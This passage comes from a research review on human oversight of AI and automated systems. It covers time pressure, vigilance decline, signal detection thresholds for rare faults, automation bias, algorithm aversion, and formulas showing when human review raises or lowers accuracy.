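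The researchers predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors under pressure. The results tended in that direction, but the increase was not significant. The test was weak because the system made only two errors at each time limit. Final accuracy was 78% to 80% at every time limit. Participants knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and they would have done much better by accepting every verdict.

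In another experiment, time pressure reduced accuracy without making people more likely to follow wrong advice. Shaw and Nave gave 485 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and access to a chatbot that gave some right answers and some confident wrong ones. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers 75% of the time with no time limit and 72% with a 30-second countdown. They followed its right answers 80% of the time with no limit and 67% with the countdown. Across all puzzles where the chatbot was available, accuracy was 52% with no limit and 39% with the countdown. Some of that drop may be due to people running out of time, since missed deadlines counted as wrong answers.

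Rieger and colleagues also found no increase in reliance on automation under time pressure. Their luggage screeners had an automatic aid for half of the bags, and those given five seconds per bag relied on it no more than those given ten. The aid was right 85% of the time, while people working without it were right 88% of the time, so the screeners had little reason to defer to it.

That suggests a possible explanation for the mixed results. Time pressure increased reliance in the puzzles and the face matching, where the aid did better than a hurried person working alone. It did not increase reliance in luggage screening, or with a chatbot that was often wrong. People may have a rough sense of whether an aid is worth following, and act on it more when time is short. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and a proper test would need to vary both the aid's quality and the time limit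 in the same experiment.

The point at which time runs short also seems to matter. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then had little time to reconsider after seeing the AI's advice. The lack of time usually made them rely less on the advice, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than rethinking it.

On longer tasks, time pressure can reverse whether people do better with AI help early or late. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 393 people had 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision based on a set of conflicting documents. Some could ask a chatbot about the documents throughout, others only in the first or last third of the time, and the rest not at all.

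With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start scored 3.8 on average, compared with 1.9 for those who got it at the end and 2.8 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, the early group scored 4.5, while the late group and the group with no chatbot both scored 5.8. The differences among the 30-minute groups could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two time limits was statistically reliable. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. That would matter for a reviewer who has to answer questions about a decision later.

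### Too much work, too little work and the inverted U

Popular accounts often explain these effects with a single curve shaped like an upside-down U, on which performance is best at a medium level of stress. The curve goes back to a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who trained about 40 mice to tell a lighter box from a darker one by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. The mice learned fastest with medium shocks on the harder versions of the task, but on the easiest version they learned faster as the shocks got stronger. Later writers replaced shocks with arousal and then with stress, and replaced learning in mice with human performance in general.

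People do work badly when their workload is very high or very low, but for different reasons. An overloaded reviewer has too little time and attention for each case, while an underloaded reviewer has plenty of time but loses track of what the system is doing because their mind wanders. The psychologists Mark Young and Neville Stanton have proposed that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little, which would leave them less able to cope with a sudden rush. This is hard to distinguish from attention going elsewhere. Plotting performance against workload as a single curve also makes it too easy to explain any result afterwards, by placing people on whichever side of the peak fits, and a manager can't use the curve to work out how many cases to assign.

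AI can raise or lower workload. One trial in the review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* covered 238 doctors and two products that draft notes from consultations. Over 12 weeks, doctors using either product reported a lower task load. The trial mainly measured how loaded and exhausted doctors felt, which is weak evidence of how carefully they checked the drafts. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software that looks for bleeding in the head. A third of them thought the extra time they spent on its false alerts outweighed its benefits.

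### Interruptions and long shifts

Interruptions add to workload because the person has to remember where they were, and may skip a step when they return. *Radiologist burnout* describes how urgent stroke and trauma scans increasingly interrupt radiologists' other reading. Uninterrupted screening sessions let them read scans in batches and keep normal anatomy fresh in mind. In a 2018 study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, 36 emergency doctors made prescribing errors at nearly three times the usual rate when interrupted. The study was observational, so some of the difference may arise because interruptions are more common at difficult moments.

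Tiredness impairs judgement, but shortening shifts may not help. In a 2004 hospital trial, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that trainee doctors made 36% more serious errors when their schedule included the traditional shifts of 24 hours or more than when it didn't. But in a larger trial in six children's intensive care units, which Landrigan's team reported in 2020, doctors made more serious errors on the schedule without the long shifts. Each doctor had more patients on that schedule, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this, so the hospitals had apparently replaced fatigue with workload as a cause of error.

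Reviewers can also become faster and more lenient over a run of cases. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes staff checking AI-generated video adverts for mistakes, such as a product that looks wrong. One reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts, 21% in the middle 20 and 12% in the last 20. Their typical time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The later adverts were probably not much better, because when the same reviewer saw the adverts with possible faults already flagged by AI, the share marked wrong stayed fairly steady, between 50% and 61%. But this was one person, and nobody established which scenes contained mistakes. The reviewer may have grown tired, learned to ignore trivial flaws, or accepted too many of the AI's flags.

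### Why workarounds often make sense

A workaround is an unofficial way of getting the job done when the official way does not work. Many hospitals have nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving a drug, so that a computer can confirm it is the right patient. In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues described 15 kinds of workaround to these systems, including keeping spare copies of patients' barcodes and scanning those instead. They traced the workarounds to 31 causes, including unreadable barcodes, flat batteries and lost wireless connections. Scanning a spare copy defeats the purpose of the check, but the patient still needs the drug when the scanner can't read a crumpled wristband.

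Even a small extra step can lead reviewers to correct fewer of an AI's errors. In the experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, people checking an AI's suggestions made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type in the right value for each error they flagged, which took extra time. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

The reviewer with 40 cases an hour and a rule of two minutes per case is in a worse position, because nobody could follow that rule and keep up. Following it would mean finishing 30 cases an hour and being 80 behind by the end of an eight-hour shift. If the reviewer instead spends 45 seconds on each of the 32 cases that look routine and three and a half minutes on each of the other eight, all 40 take 52 minutes. The reviewer then keeps up and gives the riskiest cases more time than the rule required.

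This only works if the reviewer can tell which cases are routine. If they go by the AI's confidence score, they will hurry through cases where the score is high but the AI is wrong. The log will still show 40 completed reviews an hour, so managers may never learn that the rule was impossible to follow. Managers who ask reviewers how they get through the queue, and don't punish honest answers, can decide openly whether to send fewer cases, add reviewers or accept a shorter check for some cases.

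## Watching for failures that almost never happen

Unlike a reviewer with 40 cases an hour, who has too much to do, someone supervising a system that nearly always works may go hours with nothing to find. The half-hour limit on effective watching that Bainbridge cited comes from research on this problem during the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock

British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a pointer moving round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and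 then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and later experiments found it with many kinds of sights and sounds. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's watchers. Urging them to pay closer attention had no effect.

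### Tired, bored or learning the odds

One explanation is that watching uses up limited mental resources. This would explain why detection suffers more when events come quickly, or at irregular intervals that leave no predictable moment to rest. Another explanation is that watching is monotonous and the mind wanders. Mackworth's phone call fits this better, since it gave people something different to do but hardly any rest. In 1958 H. M. Jenkins found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, which fits both explanations because people may have recovered or stopped daydreaming.

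If boredom alone explained the decline in performance over time, a busier display should reduce it. Jack Adams and colleagues found little or no decline when people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, although people missed signals throughout. But when Harry Jerison had people watch three displays, their performance began to fall from the first signal.

A third explanation is that people start a watch expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Angus Craig found strong support for this in 1978 when he reanalysed 30 published studies. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single theory will cover everything and that several causes often operate together. That seems right, and the cause matters in practice because rest should help a tired watcher but would not help one who reports less after correctly learning how rare signals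 are.

### The threshold for saying "fault"

Signal detection theory explains why learning the odds leads to misses. Suppose a number represents how faulty each AI output looks to the reviewer. Sound outputs average 0 and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, here 2. The reviewer says "fault" when the number is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

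The threshold that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is:

threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(R) ÷ d′

where R = (sound outputs ÷ faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The best threshold therefore rises as faults become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful. If half the outputs are faulty and both errors are equally harmful, R is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best threshold is 1. An ideal observer, who always uses the best threshold, catches 84% of the faults. If only 1% of outputs are faulty instead, R is 99 and the best threshold is 3.3. A typical faulty output scores 2, so the ideal observer catches about 10% of the faults.

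| Outputs that are faulty | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Faults caught | False alarms per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 790 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 46% | 160 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.1 | 44% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 84% | 1,580 |

At a fault rate of 1%, 10,000 outputs contain 100 faults. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal observer misses 90 faults and raises 5 false alarms, making 95 errors in total. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would make 100. If the threshold stayed at 1, the observer would catch 84 faults but raise nearly 1,600 false alarms.

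The table also shows that the reviewer catches a smaller share of faults as the system improves. The ideal observer catches 46% of faults when the fault rate is 10%, but only 10% of them when the rate is 1%. Fewer faults get through at the lower rate, about 90 per 10,000 outputs instead of 540, but almost all of that improvement comes from the machine making fewer faults.

Some misses are therefore a rational response to the rarity of faults. Urging reviewers to be more careful cannot remove these misses, because it changes neither how often faults occur nor what faulty outputs look like. An organisation can ask reviewers to give misses more weight, but it then has to handle more false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy produces about 19 false alarms for every fault caught.

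Misses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful in work where safety matters. Missing a cancer is far worse than recalling a healthy woman for another test. But the consequences for reviewers may be different, because a false alarm can bring an immediate complaint while a miss may never come to light. A reviewer who rarely flags anything could be responding sensibly to those incentives while serving patients badly.

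Making faults easier to see avoids most of this trade-off. If 1% of outputs are faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, raising detectability (d′) from 2 to 3 increases the share of faults caught from 10% to 49%, with about 12 false alarms per 10,000 outputs.

### What people do when targets are rare

People miss rare items more often than common ones when they search. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people played a game searching for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), which reports the study, found that detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage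 points. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items, which would reduce their sensitivity as well as raise their threshold.

Experiments that vary how often the same target appears can separate the two. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare (1–30% of searches) instead of common (40–60%), people's thresholds rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not reliably change. Novices and professionals such as radiologists did not reliably differ. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

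Rarity could cause misses by raising people's threshold for recognising a target or by making them stop searching sooner. A person watching a continuously changing screen never decides that the search is over, and in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) attribute the misses in that situation to the recognition threshold. Watching such a screen is more like supervising a live system than searching one image after another is.

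Feedback can make the problem worse. In studies that told people after every search whether they were right, the threshold shift was about one standard deviation larger than in studies without feedback. Being told "correct, nothing there" repeatedly probably teaches people how rare targets are. Mackworth found that feedback helped, but he was measuring how performance declined over a watch. Feedback might keep people alert while teaching them to expect nothing. Many reviewers get little immediate feedback at work, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the rarity effect.

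The evidence that people lose sensitivity during a long watch is weaker than the evidence that their threshold for responding rises. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found lower sensitivity by the end in most of 138 experimental conditions. In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues objected that people in many modern vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms to begin with. When the threshold rises, detections fall but false alarms cannot fall much further, so the usual calculations wrongly show a loss of sensitivity. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used a different method in 2021 and found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. Other researchers applied this method to a larger data set and again found lapses, but no evidence of lost sensitivity.

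### When the machine is watching too

Mackworth's watchers had no automation to rely on. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested what happens when people do. In the study, 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

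After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some people in the constant group had a fairly unreliable routine, so the constancy itself seems to have made detection worse. Later experiments found that monitoring was especially poor when reliability was very high, as it is in real systems, and that it got worse as people gained experience with the system.

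When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This suggests that much of the problem came from competition with the steering and fuel tasks. The finding is hard to reconcile with Mackworth's results, unless the malfunctions were easier to see than a double step of his pointer.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. A busy operator should check a system less often if it rarely fails, and will miss some failures as a result, so missed failures alone do not prove complacency. Better evidence is that people whose system varied in reliability caught more failures than others who had the same additional tasks. Settling the question would require measuring how often people checked the system and comparing that with how often they should have.

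### Supervising a partly automated car

Partly automated cars require ordinary drivers to do this kind of monitoring. The car steers and controls its speed in some conditions, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare partly automated driving with manual driving.

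Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in workload between automated and manual driving, though the results varied somewhat by measure. Drivers reacted slightly more slowly to test signals when the automation was on, which researchers usually take as a sign of higher workload. But slow reactions can also mean that a driver is underloaded and inattentive, so Vasta and Biondi warn against relying on this test alone. Drivers rated manual driving as more demanding than automated driving only when they had a side task in both conditions.

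The results for gaze were clearer. With automation on, drivers looked away from the road more, by about half a standard deviation, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias. Some of the extra looking was at the instrument panel, which a supervising driver has good reason to check, but drivers also looked more at other places off the road. The average doesn't show how many of these glances were long enough to be dangerous.

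Drivers also did more side activities, such as using a phone, but this result came mostly from three simulator samples. The seven samples from real roads showed no significant difference. Simulator drivers know they can't crash, so they may take more risks than they would on a road. But in most of the road studies, researchers were monitoring the drivers or had restricted their phone use, which would hide some of this behaviour. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias here, so the size of any increase is uncertain.

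In the two studies that compared drivers with different amounts of experience, only the experienced users of automation did more side activities with it on. In one simulator study, glances away from the road grew longer over a 40-minute drive with automation but not without it. Both findings are consistent with growing complacency, but they come from very few studies. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look for stimulation to relieve the boredom of supervising. That would explain why workload appears unchanged while gaze shifts, but their analysis did not test it.

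### Which remedies work

Short watches have good support from laboratory work, including Mackworth's on half-hour breaks and Jenkins's on 30-second interruptions. Rotation gives each watcher a break while someone else takes over, which isn't possible for a person driving alone. It also works less well when the process is complicated. Operators like those Bainbridge described need time to get a feel for the plant, so swapping them every half hour would leave whoever was on duty constantly catching up. Breaks also don't remove the rarity effect, because failures are just as rare for a rested watcher.

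Giving people something active to do can help if it involves the thing they are watching. The extra tasks in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment drew attention elsewhere, but occasionally handing control of the automated task back to the operator can prevent complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this effect as well established.

An active task can also change how people search. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments with 125 adults in total. People picked the item most similar to a target in every display, even when no target was there, instead of reporting whether one was present. This greatly reduced the rarity effect, perhaps because people could no longer get into the habit of answering "no". Reviewers of AI drafts might similarly be asked to name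 the weakest claim in each one, though these experiments didn't test anything that complicated.

Another approach is to change what people expect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, lowered people's thresholds for a while after targets became rare again. Seeded errors, which are known faults placed in the work stream, may have a similar effect. In one mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people flag too much. Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024), in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, note that the low prevalence effect persisted in earlier research even when experimenters explicitly warned people about it.

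Many partly automated cars monitor the driver's attention with a sensor in the steering wheel or a camera pointed at the face. Vasta and Biondi cite studies in which sound or vibration warnings reduced distraction, and guidelines that recommend sound over visual alerts, which can draw the eyes from the road. A camera is more informative than a wheel sensor because drivers can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. But they can also look at the road while thinking about something else, so a system that keeps their eyes forward may not make them much better at noticing a rare failure. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that, in a laboratory search task, showing people where they had looked did not make them better at finding targets.

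## Following advice that is wrong, and overriding advice that is right

Many reviewers get a suggested answer from the system on every case, rather than waiting for a rare failure. They can err by accepting a bad suggestion or rejecting a good one, and experiments have found many instances of both.

### How a suggestion affects judgement

When software labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" before a doctor has looked at it, the label can anchor the doctor's judgement, meaning that the doctor starts from the label and adjusts too little. A doctor who would otherwise have put the chance of pneumonia at 30% might settle on 60%. The label can also affect where the doctor looks for evidence. The doctor may look hard for cloudy patches in the lungs and only glance at the ribs. In the extreme case, the doctor relies on the label and signs the report without really examining the image.

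In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. One group had only instruments, and the other also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to mention an event, the group with the computer missed the event more often than the group without it. People with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that their instruments contradicted. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes the psychologists' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

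Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Pilots had to work out whether ice was building up on the wings or the tail. Those with a decision aid chose the right response more often than those without one when the advice was correct, but did worse when it was wrong, although they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the type of icing.

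In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that automation bias and complacency both result from how people divide their attention. A person with several things to do shifts attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. As a result, someone monitoring the machine is slow to notice a failure, and someone reviewing its advice misses evidence that would show when the advice is wrong.

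Some of the best evidence comes from experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults, and participants could verify its diagnosis by checking a few readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the researchers knew which ones each person had looked at. In one study, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and in another, 75% did. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to verify it. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

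A few participants opened every relevant reading and still accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of them noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway, while others looked at the readings without taking them in. A log of which records a reviewer opened is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked them.

### Doctors given wrong suggestions

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all eight suggestions, but some doctors saw them labelled as coming from an AI and others as coming from an experienced radiologist.

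Doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whatever its label. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% rejected it both times. Among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who read fewer X-rays, the figures were 42% and 17%. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy. Some of these errors would presumably have happened without the advice, but the experiment had no group without advice for comparison.

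In the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the 40 suggested categories were wrong. On those cases, the most experienced readers were accurate 45.5% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports accuracy of only 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and 19.8% among the least experienced.

The researchers in that experiment made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI, and 30% of them were wrong, a much higher rate than a hospital would be likely to tolerate. The results show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence an expert, but they can't be used to estimate how many mistakes a real product causes.

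*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients whose heart tracings had been wrongly diagnosed by software as showing atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Doctors accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Language models and live advice

Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't reliably protect people from following its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions.

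Doctors given sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given planted errors in half of their suggestions scored 73.3%. The errors probably lowered scores on the affected cases by about twice the average difference of 11.6 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the chatbot. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether doctors do better with one that is wrong half the time or with none. The same training course may work better with a prompt at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in another 72 doctors.

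A Spanish experiment, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), addressed the missing comparison. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while software listened and generated possible diagnoses. The doctors saw these diagnoses during the conversation in 140 consultations, and the software kept them hidden in the other 120.

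With diagnostic software, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. When the software displayed a wrong leading suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still matched it 40% of the time. People and software often make the same mistake on the same hard case, so counting every shared error as automation bias overestimates the problem. The difference of about 17 percentage points between the displayed and hidden conditions may reflect deference, though it was not statistically significant.

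The benefit seemed to come entirely from difficult cases. The software raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest quarter. Some of this pattern is probably an artefact of defining difficulty by how the unassisted doctors had done. A case on which those doctors were unlucky counted as hard, and the doctors using the software would tend to do better on it even if the software didn't help. The researchers also barred the unassisted doctors from looking anything up, and one of the study's authors is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

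In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would discover an AI's mistakes by seeing what happened to their patients. The disease and the drug were invented. Physicians saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups.

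In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the physicians gave about 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0, but the 118 physicians gave 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

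Part of the problem was that following the labels hid the evidence against them. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, which is too few to show how patients do without the drug. Vinas and colleagues also point out that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. An earlier version of the study with members of the public gave similar results without describing the labels as AI-based, so the problem may be trust in labels generally.

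### Good advice that people reject

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. Researchers now often use the term for any unwarranted distrust of algorithmic advice. Other experiments have found the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm.

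People can also underuse good advice without disliking algorithms. In a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have asked it poor questions, but many evidently had access to better answers than they gave. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both partly reflected the same evidence.

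*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of data on when people follow or override AI advice. It covers more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

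People mostly stuck with their first answer whether or not the advice was good. That protected them from some bad advice, but advice that contradicted them was more often right than wrong. Berger and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been about 4.5 percentage points higher if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, had settled each disagreement. This is because the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right. When the AI was wrong, the second person would have rejected its answer less often, in 47% of disagreements. Between 22% and 49% of cases would have needed a second person.

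These results seem to contradict the experiments in which doctors followed wrong suggestions. One likely reason is that people defend an opinion they have already formed, but may never form one if they see the suggestion first. The tasks and participants also differed, so the timing of the suggestion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

People's stated opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they treat its advice. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for one piece of student work. They told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers could easily work out the fair grade from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers the fair grade was 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh, and for others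 it was 2, so the proposed grade was too lenient.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After statistical adjustment, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the average gap was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 points with the AI label, with no reliable difference between them. Teachers left much of the error in place under either label, so the proposed grade affected their grading much more than its supposed source did.

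On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, and they rated the AI grader as less able than the human one. Yet the paper's statistical analysis suggests that they deferred more to harsh grades from the AI mostly because they believed it was more able. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings, which teachers gave only after they had chosen a grade. The finding that an AI label can increase deference to a harsh grade is better supported than the explanation for it. The task was also artificially easy, and teachers might defer more or less in real grading.

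### When a reviewer makes the results worse

Whether a reviewer improves accuracy depends on how the two kinds of mistake balance. For a reviewer who sees every output:

T = a·k + (1 − a)·c

Here T is the accuracy of the person and AI together, a is the accuracy of the AI alone, k is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer keeps, and c is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer replaces with the right answer.

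Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time (a = 0.95), and the reviewer keeps 97% of its right outputs (k = 0.97) and corrects 40% of its wrong ones (c = 0.40). Out of 10,000 outputs, the AI gets 9,500 right and 500 wrong. The reviewer corrects 200 of the wrong ones but makes 285 of the right ones wrong. That leaves 9,415 correct, so accuracy after review (T) is 0.9415, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone.

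Review breaks even when the number of errors fixed equals the number of correct outputs spoiled. It improves accuracy if:

(1 − a)·c > a·(1 − k)

| AI accuracy alone | Share of errors the reviewer must fix, if they spoil 3% of correct outputs | Share of correct outputs the reviewer can afford to spoil, if they fix 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 27% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 57% | 2.1% |
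| 97% | 97% | 1.2% |
| 99% | Impossible | 0.4% |

As the AI improves, it quickly becomes harder for a reviewer to raise accuracy. Once the AI is right more than about 97.1% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs lowers accuracy even if they fix every error. Reviewers also tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If they intervene more readily, they correct a larger share of the errors but usually also spoil more correct outputs.

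By a rough estimate from Berger and colleagues' averages, people kept about 82% of the AI's correct answers and fixed about 45% of its wrong ones, assuming that those who agreed with the AI at first did not change their minds. The AI was right 77% of the time, so these rates imply that people's final answers were right about 73.5% of the time. The averages combine very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

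An organisation can improve the balance between these two errors by giving people only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a task in which the AI and people rated whether statements were factually accurate. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and people alone 75.1%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people rated only the cases where the AI had low confidence and the AI rated the rest. On those low-confidence cases, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Judging by these figures, people rated only about 15% of the cases.

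An organisation most needs an independent opinion when an AI has low confidence in its answer, but showing people the AI's answers in these cases can undo some of the benefit of asking them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when its first choice was right, but did not significantly raise it when its first choice was wrong. Seeing the model's output directly also led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

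### Why less accurate review can still be worthwhile

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Let M be the harm from leaving a wrong output uncorrected and F the harm from spoiling a correct one. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, review reduces total harm if:

(1 − a)·c·M > a·(1 − k)·F

In the example where review fixed 200 errors and spoiled 285 correct outputs, review is worthwhile if M is more than about 1.4 times F. In cancer screening, M could easily be a much larger multiple of F, so a programme could reasonably accept many unnecessary tests for each cancer found.

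This calculation is more useful when done separately for each kind of error, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which errors a reviewer fixes. A reviewer might fix most of the grossly wrong outputs but few of the subtle ones. An overall c of 0.40 then understates the reviewer's value if the gross errors are the most harmful, but could overstate it if the subtle ones are.

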